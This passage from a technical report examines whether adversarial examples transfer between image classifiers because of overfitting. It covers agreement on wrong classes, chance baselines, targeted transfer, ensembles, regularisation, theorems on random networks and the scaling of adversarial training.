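The commonly cited range of 12% to 40% comes from the optimisation attack. The 40% is the agreement between two ResNets that were not used to make the examples. VGG-16, the model used to make them, agreed with the other networks only 17% to 23% of the time under that attack. The ResNets agreed with one another more than with any other network under all three attacks, so architecture or training procedure evidently affects which wrong class a network gives.

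These percentages come from small samples. All 100 examples from the optimisation attack fooled VGG-16, and GoogLeNet misclassified 95 of them, so agreement of 16.84% means 16 of those 95 photographs. The differences among VGG-16's four pairs could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between any of these figures and 0.1% could not.

In the optimisation attack on VGG-16, the root mean square change was 22.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that untargeted attacks with a smaller limit, a change of up to 16 to any pixel, can damage an image enough to lower every model's accuracy, whether or not the models are sensitive to the same directions. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of about the same size as the VGG-16 perturbations, the five networks made errors on 14% to 33% of the images. On the examples made for VGG-16,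 the other four networks made errors on 78% to 95%. The kind of general damage that random noise does could therefore explain some of the errors, but not most of them. This is only a partial check, because a structured perturbation may hide more of the picture than random noise of equal size.

Damage could also produce agreement if every network had the same favourite answer for a spoiled image. There was some of this. VGG-16 called 15% of the examples "jigsaw puzzle", and the other networks gave that answer for 7% to 12%. "Prayer rug" and "African chameleon" were also common. To see how much agreement such favourites would produce, suppose that VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each chose a label at random, with the frequencies that they actually showed:

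| Label | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Prayer rug | 5% | 12% | 0.60% |
| African chameleon | 7% | 4% | 0.28% |

These three labels would make the two networks agree by chance about 2% of the time. VGG-16 gave no other wrong label for more than 4% of the examples, so the remaining labels together could add at most about three percentage points. The observed agreement was 17%. Wrong labels that both networks give often therefore raise the chance level well above 0.1%, but they don't explain most of the agreement. The rest must depend on the particular photograph, either because its true class resembles some other class or because the perturbation pushes both networks towards the same wrong class.

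All five networks were trained on ImageNet, so this experiment, unlike the one with two halves of MNIST, cannot rule out that the networks chose the same wrong class because they overfit to the same quirks in the training images.

### Similar models and different mistakes

Waseda and colleagues made the most systematic measurements, and the only ones that show how agreement changes as models become more alike. They used three datasets with ten classes each. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, while CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For the photographs, they trained VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. They trained three copies of each architecture. Two copies started from the same initial weights and differed only in the random order of the training images and in dropout, which switches off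 random units during training. The third started from different weights. They also compared each source model with earlier versions of itself, saved during training.

The tests used 2,000 images that every model classified correctly. The Euclidean limit was 1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for STL-10. On the 0 to 255 scale, these limits keep the root mean square change per pixel value to at most 9 for Fashion-MNIST, 5 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for STL-10. Badly damaged images are therefore much less of a concern here than in the ImageNet experiment.

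Most adversarial examples that fooled both the source and target models caused the same mistake in both. This held for one-step attacks and for ten-step projected gradient descent. Both the fooled ratio and the same-mistake ratio were higher when the models came from the same family, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, or when the target was an earlier version of the source.

Across target models, the correlation between the fooled ratio and the same-mistake ratio was above 0.99. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that whatever makes an example transfer also leads the models to the same class. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fooled ratio includes same mistakes. It can be near 1 even if there are large differences in how often two models agree once both are wrong (conditional agreement). Suppose every target model made different mistakes on exactly 10% of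 the examples, while the fooled ratio ranged from 20% to 80%. The same-mistake ratio would then range from 10% to 70%, and the correlation would be exactly 1, but conditional agreement would range from 50% to 87.5%.

Models also made the same mistake more often when their decision boundaries lay at similar distances from the images. Waseda and colleagues moved each of 1,000 images along the source model's gradient and recorded how far it had to go before each model changed its answer. The average difference between the two models' distances had a correlation below −0.90 with the same-mistake ratio, even though this measure ignores which wrong class lies beyond the boundary.

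On STL-10, when the attack was a single step towards a class chosen in advance, two networks with the same architecture and initial weights made different mistakes on about 20% of the examples that fooled the source model. The two networks also had the same training images, so they differed only in the order of those images and in dropout. Even a network and an earlier version of itself made some different mistakes. One would expect such disagreements if part of each model's vulnerability were an accident of its own training.

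STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so overfitting is also most likely on this dataset. But its images are larger and the perturbation limit was different, so we can't attribute the 20% to the shortage of data.

Larger perturbations did not remove the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the same-mistake ratio rose with the perturbation limit, but the different-mistake ratio stayed about constant or rose too. The additional same mistakes came mostly from examples that had not fooled the target model before, rather than from different mistakes. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation hardly transferred. They often failed even on the source model's own checkpoint from epoch 80 of 100, so there were too few shared errors to compare classes.

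Perturbations made for one model tend to send other models to the same wrong class, even though a small perturbation can also send two models to different wrong classes. With access to both networks, Waseda and colleagues designed single perturbations to send the two networks to different classes chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, this worked on both networks at once for 95.4% of images with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and for 92.0% with two ResNet-18s that had started from the same weights.

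Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on FGVC-Aircraft, which has 10,000 photographs of aircraft in 100 variants, such as the Boeing 737-700, to see whether the tendency holds with more classes. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the classes, two models would agree about 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks again caused the same mistakes at a high rate. Targeted attacks did so much less often, in 6.0% to 9.8% of the examples that fooled both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. When untargeted examples led the two networks to different wrong variants, the variants often came from the same manufacturer, so coarser labels would have counted some of these different mistakes as agreement.

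### Few recent measurements of the wrong class

It is hard to find measurements from 2025 or 2026 that record which wrong class the target model gives, at least for untargeted attacks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, says that researchers measure transfer by the attack's success rate or by how much the target model's performance drops. Those measures suit security research, because an attacker who only wants an error does not care which one.

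*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, follows this practice. It reports success rates of 72% to 82.4% for transfer between convolutional networks and 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Newer architectures therefore also share errors, but two transformers that are both wrong about a scan may still give different diagnoses. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found average success rates of 7.2% and 19.5% for two attacks. Because the only classes are real and fake, detectors that misclassify the same input always assign it the same wrong class.

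Studies of targeted attacks record the assigned class, because an attack succeeds only if the model assigns the class the attacker chose. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), an improved attack still had success rates of only below 10% against three transformer-based networks. These low rates do not contradict the high agreement between models under untargeted attacks, because targeted attacks are much harder.

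*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows images that a group of models built to resist attacks all classified correctly before an attack, and all assigned to the same wrong class after it. For example, they classified a ship in the air as a plane, and an ambulance and a golf cart, both labelled as cars, as trucks. The paper doesn't give a rate for this agreement.

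## Is the agreement more than confusion between similar classes?

Confusion between similar classes could explain some of the agreement, but not all of it. When a perturbation pushes an image out of its class, the image may fall into the most similar class, and any two competent models will agree that a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. On ImageNet, this could account for much of the agreement under untargeted attacks. But attackers can also choose a distant class in advance, and the best attacks now often produce that class on networks the attacker never used, which similarity between classes cannot explain.

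Similarity between classes could explain which wrong class the models choose, but not why a perturbation made for one model also fools another when random noise of the same size usually doesn't. The case against overfitting relies on both this transfer and the models' agreement on the wrong class, so it matters how much agreement remains after accounting for similar classes.

### A fairer chance level

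Suppose that two models misclassify the same altered cats. Each independently answers "dog" 60% of the time, "frog" 20% and "deer" 20%. They then agree on

$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44$$

or 44% of the cats, even though neither model's answer tells us anything about the other's. Even spreading over nine wrong classes would give 11%. In general, if $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of the two models' wrong answers that fall in class $k$, the agreement expected by chance is

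$$\sum_k p_k \, q_k$$

This chance level has to be calculated separately for each true class. Imagine ten classes that form five similar pairs, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Each class sends 60% of its errors to its partner and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight. Two independent models would then give the same wrong label to 38% of the images they both got wrong. But if we pooled the errors from all ten classes, every label would be equally common, and the formula would give only 10%. The correction in the previous section used pooled errors, so it allowed for labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" that networks give to any spoiled image, but not for the similarity of particular classes. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs from a thousand classes, far too few to calculate a chance level for each class.

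The formula also implies that two independent models can't agree more often than either one gives its most common wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network and softmax regression agreed on 84.6% of the digits that both got wrong. For similarity between digits to explain this, at least 84.6% of the errors on each digit, on average, would have to be the same wrong digit. Perhaps most altered 4s are classified as 9s, but it seems unlikely that all ten digits are mistaken for one other digit that consistently.

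The similarity explanation avoids this ceiling if similarity depends on the individual image, not just its class. One 4 may look like a 9 and another like a 6, and two models may agree about each of them. Agreement could then reach 100% even if no class is usually mistaken for one particular other class. Testing this version requires knowing which classes the models gave high probability for each image before the attack.

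The main published comparisons use the lower bar. Liu and colleagues called their agreement rates surprisingly high because there were 999 wrong classes to choose from, and Waseda and colleagues compared their results on 100 types of aircraft with a chance level of 1%. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa does make a correction for uneven labels. It subtracts the agreement expected from each model's label frequencies, and divides by the most that could have remained:

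$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

If two models agreed on 63% of the altered cats above, kappa would be 0.34 with the 44% chance level and 0.58 with the 11% level. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a kappa based on label counts to find models that disagree, so that they can defend against attacks as a group. That kappa covers right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show whether two models that are both wrong agree more than the similarity between classes would explain.

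### Shared mistakes without an attack

Models also give the same wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, with equal chances, among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

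Models agreed more when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Errors in the answer key could contribute to this pattern, because every model that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

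Both studies calculate the chance level by assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly. Goel and colleagues reasonably point out that the options in a multiple-choice question can appear in any order, so "option B" is not a class with a frequency of its own. This doesn't apply to image classifiers, because "dog" means the same thing for every image.

An even spread of wrong answers across the options is too weak a baseline for these questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was attractive. The strength of this attraction varies a lot between questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions, each with ten options, that all 37 language models in the study got wrong. If the models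 had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, spread roughly evenly across that range.

Researchers have also measured whether image classifiers fail on the same ordinary images. A common measure is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It corrects for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance. But as Goel and colleagues point out, it doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If one model calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, that still counts as agreement.

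The language models are only an analogy for image classifiers under attack, but they show that models can agree on a wrong answer because the question makes it an easy mistake. An adversarial perturbation might only stop the classifiers from giving the right answer, and they then give the alternative they already agreed on.

### Where altered images end up

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, tested how often this happens. They took 19,025 photographs that five convolutional networks and two vision transformers all classified correctly. From these they made 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another. They then checked which classes the target model had ranked as most likely for the original photograph.

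The target model ranked the correct class first for each unaltered photograph. In 71% of cases, its wrong answer for the altered version was one of the next four classes in that ranking, out of 999 wrong classes. In nearly 60% of cases, it was one of the next two.

The wrong classes were also related in meaning to the correct ones. The table shows how often an altered image of an animal was still classified within the same group, and how often this would happen if errors were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes.

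| Group | Classes in group | Errors that stayed in the group | With even spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

These attacks aimed to make the source model predict a selected class. Ozbulak and colleagues counted an example as an untargeted transfer if the target model predicted neither that class nor the correct one. Since selected classes rarely transfer, the two models probably made different mistakes in most cases. The source model predicted the selected class, while the target model predicted a class similar to the true one.

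Two details of the experiment could have affected the 71%. The attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, which favours classes just across the boundary. One of the two attacks could also change each pixel by up to 38 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than twice the usual limit of 16. Smaller perturbations might give a different share.

We can use these results to estimate how much agreement similarity alone would produce on ImageNet. Suppose that two models have the same four runner-up classes for a photograph and choose among them independently. About 59.6% of each model's errors go to the first two runners-up and 11.5% to the other two. If each pair of classes splits its share evenly, the models agree on

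$$2 \times 0.298^2 + 2 \times 0.0575^2 \approx 0.18$$

or 18% of their shared errors. If the first runner-up took the whole 59.6% and the third took the whole 11.5%, they would agree on 37%.

In Liu and colleagues' untargeted experiment, conditional agreement was 13% to 23% for pairs of models that were not both ResNets, and 24% to 43% for pairs of ResNets. Similarity between classes could therefore account for all of the agreement in the first group and much of it in the second. The estimate is rough because the two experiments used different attacks, and because real models don't have identical runners-up, which would lower the figure. Still, the agreement is much less striking compared with 18% than with 0.1%, so it is weak evidence that the perturbation itself directs models to a particular class.

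### Distant classes

A better test is to choose a class that the image does not resemble and see whether other models also give it. Liu and colleagues chose such a class by hand for each of their 100 photographs, such as hamster for broccoli and bee house for a zebra. When they made the adversarial examples for a single network, that network gave the chosen class every time, but the other four networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the photographs. When they increased the typical change per pixel from about 23 to about 31, the range was still only 0% to 5%.

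This fits the similarity explanation, because networks often agree when an image can be mistaken for a similar class and hardly ever when the attacker targets a dissimilar one. But the result would be the same if the networks shared patterns for the dissimilar class and the attack failed to find them.

### An attack can overfit its source model

An attack adjusts a perturbation to work on the source model, much as training adjusts parameters to work on the training examples. Success on the source model is like training accuracy, and success on a target model is like test accuracy. An attack that uses one source model has, in effect, a single training example, so it can exploit quirks of that model that other models don't share.

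In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found a pattern that fits this description. They made adversarial examples for four closely related ImageNet networks and tried each network's examples on the other three. The figures below cover only examples that fooled the source model and count any error by the target model as a transfer.

| Attack | Aim | Transfer rate |
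|---|---|---|
| One step | Away from the correct class | 47–59% |
| Many steps | Away from the correct class | 30–46% |
| Many steps | Towards the least likely class | 9–15% |

The attack in the last row fooled its source model more than 99% of the time but transferred least. The one-step attack was the least successful on its source model and transferred best. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that attacks with many steps overfit the source network's parameters, but did not test this. The first two rows are the better evidence for this explanation because they differ mainly in the number of steps. The last attack also had a harder aim, which may account for part of its low transfer rate.

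If overfitting is the problem, an attack on several models at once should transfer better, just as a larger training set usually improves test accuracy. In the linear calculation from earlier in the report, averaging $N$ models leaves their shared signal $\mu$ unchanged but cuts the squared length of the noise from about $d\sigma^2$ to $d\sigma^2/N$. An attack on all $N$ models follows this average, so a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the score of a new model by about

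$$\epsilon \, \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + d\sigma^2/N}}$$

With $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $d\sigma^2 = 9$, this is $0.32\epsilon$ for an attack on one model and $0.55\epsilon$ for an attack on four. The perturbation is no larger and the new model has just as much in common with the others, but the attack on four models wastes less of the perturbation on quirks. A failed transfer from one model therefore doesn't prove that the models have nothing in common.

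An attack that overfits to its source model doesn't prove that the model overfitted its training data. The attack can exploit a quirk that came from random initial weights as easily as one from a mislabelled photograph. But it does suggest that models have some weak spots that they don't share, which the overfitting hypothesis predicts.

### Attacks made on several models

Liu and colleagues repeated their test with distant classes, but made each example for four networks and tried it on the fifth. The table compares the results with those of their attacks on a single network at about the same perturbation size, a typical change of 30 to 31 per pixel. It gives the share of photographs for which the chosen class was the fifth network's top answer or among its top five.

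| Network not used in the attack | Top answer, attack on one network | Top answer, attack on four | Top five, attack on one network | Top five, attack on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–5% | 38% | 3–10% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 1–8% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–2% | 46% | 2–6% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 3–5% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1% | 11% | 1–4% | 32% |

The perturbations were about the same size, so size can't explain the improvement. Confusion between similar classes can't explain it either, because the researchers chose classes far from the originals in meaning. Random noise never produced the chosen classes. So the networks must respond to some of the same patterns for a hamster or a bee house, even when those patterns are added to a photograph of something else.

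How much they share depends on the network. When a ResNet was the fifth network, the attack had used the other two ResNets, so the rates of 38% to 46% partly reflect similarity within one family. The rates for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet better show what different designs have in common. Only 24 photographs reached their chosen class on VGG-16 and 11 on GoogLeNet, but in comparable attacks that used only one network, at most one photograph did so on GoogLeNet.

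Liu and colleagues also submitted altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data they did not know. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so they judged by eye whether its answers were close to the chosen class. For a photograph of rose hips altered towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". They judged that a considerable proportion of the examples made for several networks received labels close to the chosen class. This is some evidence that the shared patterns are not accidents of one training set, although Clarifai may have trained on some of the same photographs.

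Waseda and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. They chose a wrong class at random for each of 5,000 images and attacked ResNet-18, either alone or together with DenseNet-121. The target model was VGG-16, which neither attack used.

| Attack made on | ResNet-18 not fooled | Only ResNet-18 fooled | Same mistake | Different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 426 | 250 |
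| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 842 | 216 |

Adding a second network to the attack nearly doubled the number of same mistakes, even though only 3,012 examples fooled ResNet-18, down from 4,586. Conditional agreement rose from 63% to 80%. Waseda and colleagues had predicted that different mistakes would become rarer, because an attack on two networks should favour patterns that many models use. The number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but their share of the examples that fooled ResNet-18 rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that same mistakes became more common than that different mistakes became rarer.

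Choosing the class at random also makes the chance level simpler to calculate. If ResNet-18's wrong class is equally likely to be any of the nine, a model whose wrong class is independent of it will match it 11% of the time, even if that model predicts dog far more often than truck. Both 63% and 80% are well above that.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because conditional agreement covers only examples that fool VGG-16, and those may be mainly the ones that happened to be aimed at a similar class. About one image in nine, or 556 of the 5,000, would have been aimed at the wrong class that VGG-16 was most likely to confuse it with. In principle, all 426 same mistakes from the first attack could be of this kind. Of the 842 from the second attack, at least 286 or so must have involved some other class, provided that ResNet-18 gave the chosen class whenever it was fooled. The published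 counts do not guarantee this, because they include every case where the two models give the same wrong class, whether or not it is the chosen one.

### Targeted transfer in 2026

Attacks have since improved and no longer need several source models. Wang and colleagues compared targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, each with a class chosen in advance. No pixel value could change by more than 16, so the perturbations were smaller than those of Liu and colleagues. Both attacks in the table used only ResNet-50 as the source model, and both made it output the chosen class for 100% of the photographs.

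| Target model | Type | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 5.0% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 7.4% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 7.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.8% | 41.5% |
| PiT | Transformer | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 13.9% | 93.6% |
| Swin | Transformer | 5.0% | 84.3% |

This is the clearest evidence that a low rate of targeted transfer can be due to the attack. Both columns used the same source model, target models, photographs and limit on the perturbation. The stronger attack produced the chosen class on VGG-16 for four photographs in five, although the weaker attack's results alone might have suggested that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 share almost nothing. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the poor transfer of another attack, which always succeeded on ResNet-50, to overfitting to features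 of the source model.

Results for the same method can also vary between experiments. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reported the success rates below 10% against three transformer-based networks mentioned in the previous section. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, that paper's method produced the chosen class on 23% to 73% of photographs, depending on the transformer. A low rate in one experiment is therefore best treated as a minimum for what two models share.

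High rates are also limited evidence. A perturbation of up to 16 per pixel might add faint but recognisable parts of the chosen object, and it would not be surprising if several models recognised them. The networks may also have learned the same accidental patterns in the ImageNet training data. The agreement does not extend to every model, since the stronger attack produced the chosen class for only 0.2% of the photographs on an adversarially trained network.

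## Are simpler, regularised or averaged models less vulnerable?

Simpler models are not reliably less vulnerable. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks doesn't help much either, since in the best-known test the average was about as easy to fool as a single network. Regularisation helps within a given type of model. But when networks train on adversarial examples, larger ones resist attacks better than small ones, which is hard to explain if excess capacity is the problem.

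Part of the confusion comes from the word "complexity", which can mean the number of parameters, how steeply a model's output changes with its input, or how closely the model fits the noise in its training data. The overfitting hypothesis is about fitting noise, but many experiments vary only the number of parameters or the steepness.

### Linear models and RBF networks

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several types of model on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method and a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel. People can still read the perturbed digits easily, because nearly every pixel in the originals is either black or white.

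| Model | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Softmax regression has too few weights to fit many accidental patterns in its training data, and an even simpler model, logistic regression, was no less vulnerable. With one weight per pixel, it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary 3s and 7s and 99% of altered ones. These results contradict the prediction that models too simple to overfit will be safe. Linear models are vulnerable because small changes to hundreds of pixels add up.

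The table doesn't show that softmax regression is more vulnerable than the maxout network. A perturbation of 0.25 is large enough to fool both models nearly every time, and a smaller one might give a different result. The attack's single step is the most damaging perturbation for logistic regression but only approximates it for a deep network. A stronger attack would probably have fooled the maxout network more often.

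The RBF network is also a simple model, but it computes a different kind of function. Each of its units stores a pattern $m$ and responds to an input $x$ with

$$\exp\big(-\beta \|x - m\|^2\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the response fades with distance. A linear unit, by contrast, responds more and more strongly as the input moves further in one direction. The network's confidence was 60.6% on ordinary test images and 1.2% on the adversarial examples it got wrong. (Its outputs for the ten digits are separate and need not add up to 100%, so confidence can fall below 10%.) It was still wrong more than half the time, but a user could have discarded nearly all of those answers by ignoring any with low confidence.

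Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast with 10,000 images of random noise. They counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8% and the RBF network on none.

RBF networks have not replaced other models, because their units tolerate little variation in the input and therefore generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep versions, but all those that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high training error. Later work made deep RBF networks more practical, and *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that relatively few adversarial examples transfer between them and convolutional networks. The kind of function a model computes therefore seems to affect both how vulnerable it is and how many errors it shares with other models.

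### Averages, penalties and noise

Averaging networks gave little protection in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, although it should cancel quirks specific to each network. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights, the dropout and the order of the training images. The average of the twelve misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples made to fool it, compared with 89.4% for a single network. When the examples were made to fool only one of the twelve, the average still misclassified 87.9%.

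The 91.1% is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. In the linear calculation from earlier, with noise three times as long as the signal, averaging twelve models makes the smallest successful perturbation about 2.4 times as large ($\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{1.75}$). Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks needed a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, which an increase by the same factor would raise to about 0.14. An attack of 0.25 would still have succeeded, so the experiment could not have detected an improvement of this size.

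The 87.9% is better evidence. In the same calculation, most of the length of an attack on one of the twelve models goes into that model's own noise. To fool the average, the attack would have to be about 5.7 times as large as a perturbation that just fools the model itself. That is about 0.34 per pixel, which is over the attack's limit, so the attack should usually have failed. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and treats the networks as linear, but it suggests that quirks from the random seed are not the main cause of the vulnerability. It does not rule out quirks of the training images, because all twelve networks learned from the same images and averaging would not remove shared quirks.

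The evidence on regularisation is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights in a maxout network's first layer. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck at a training error above 5%. With smaller coefficients, it trained properly but the penalty had no regularisation benefit. The paper doesn't report error rates under attack for these networks, so this result is weak evidence about vulnerability.

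For Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers, moving from the weakest regularisation penalty to the strongest more than doubled the change an attacker had to make to the input, but also more than tripled the training error.

Adding random noise to the training images is another common way to discourage overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with random changes of any size up to 0.25. Their error rates on adversarial examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without noise. Random noise rarely moves an image far in the harmful direction, so the training images contain few changes like those an attacker would make.

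Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on adversarial examples, but they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used to train it. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with large perturbations, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to those examples and have no resistance to projected gradient descent.

Generative training constrains a model further, because the model must learn what the inputs look like as well as how to classify them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model, which misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% of the adversarial examples.

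### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has not seen any data, so it cannot have overfitted. But several theorems prove that networks with random weights almost always have adversarial examples. In these theorems, the sign of the network's single output gives the class, and an adversarial example is a nearby input that flips the sign. There are no right answers to compare a random network's outputs with, so the theorems concern how easily the class changes, not accuracy.

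The reason is easiest to see for a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions and length $\sqrt{d}$, and the weights are random with a total length of about 1. The score $f(x)$ then follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so it lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Moving the input along the weight vector changes the score by 1 for each unit of distance, so a perturbation of length 2 is enough to change the sign for about 95% of inputs. That is about 7% of the input's length for MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, and about 0.5% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 dimensions.

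The theorems extend this result to networks that are not linear:

- Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved it for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. (A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.) Following the gradient changes the sign within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for most inputs from any distribution.
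- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough for two-layer networks, including networks with many more units than input dimensions, as long as the number of units is not exponential in the dimension.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, for a wide range of widths.

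The proofs by Bubeck and colleagues and by Bartlett and colleagues show that random networks are nearly linear close to any given input. In a two-layer network with smooth units, the gradient has length about 1, and moving the input a distance $r$ changes the gradient by only about $r/\sqrt{d}$, so the gradient stays almost constant over a much longer distance than the attacker needs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider class of units, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work.

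Depth is an exception. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples.

These theorems show that a network can be easy to fool without overfitting, but they don't explain why trained networks are easy to fool, because training changes the weights. Tanay and Griffin's experiment with clean artificial images showed that training can even remove a linear classifier's vulnerability. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in the way that random ones are.

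In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, scaling each image to a length of 28 ($\sqrt{784}$). For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. The theorem gives a distance of about 1, up to logarithmic factors, so trained networks are vulnerable at roughly similar distances, though perhaps for different reasons.

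The theorems also don't explain why the same examples fool different models. The gradients of two independent random networks are almost at right angles, so on MNIST a perturbation made for one would typically change the other's score only about 1/28 as much. When adversarial examples do transfer, the cause must be something the networks have in common, such as their data or the way they were trained.

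### Larger networks under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more capacity than one that only has to be accurate on ordinary images. In their illustration, each point is surrounded by a small square containing all its perturbed versions. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the squares around them. Separating the squares can take a much more winding boundary.

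They tested the idea on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Their smallest convolutional network had layers of 2 and 4 filters followed by 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained on examples made by projected gradient descent gave every image the same class, although they could learn the digits from ordinary images. Larger networks fitted the adversarial examples better. A network with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units classified 89.3% of test images correctly under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the best network classified 45.8% correctly.

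Extra capacity also helped without adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues claim this only for one-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a convolutional network made it more resistant to gradient-based attacks but more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation. It concludes that capacity brings no "real robustness". *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* argues that Mądry and colleagues' networks left much of their capacity unused, and that unneeded capacity is a liability. These objections make it doubtful that size alone protects a network, but they don't explain why small networks failed to learn anything under adversarial training.

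Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of size and data separately. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. For data of a given quality, a formula of this form fitted the loss under attack:

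$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are positive constants. According to the formula, adding parameters always helps when the amount of data is fixed. But a larger network takes more computation per image, so with a fixed budget it has to train on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best use of ten times the computation was to make both the network and the dataset about three times as large.

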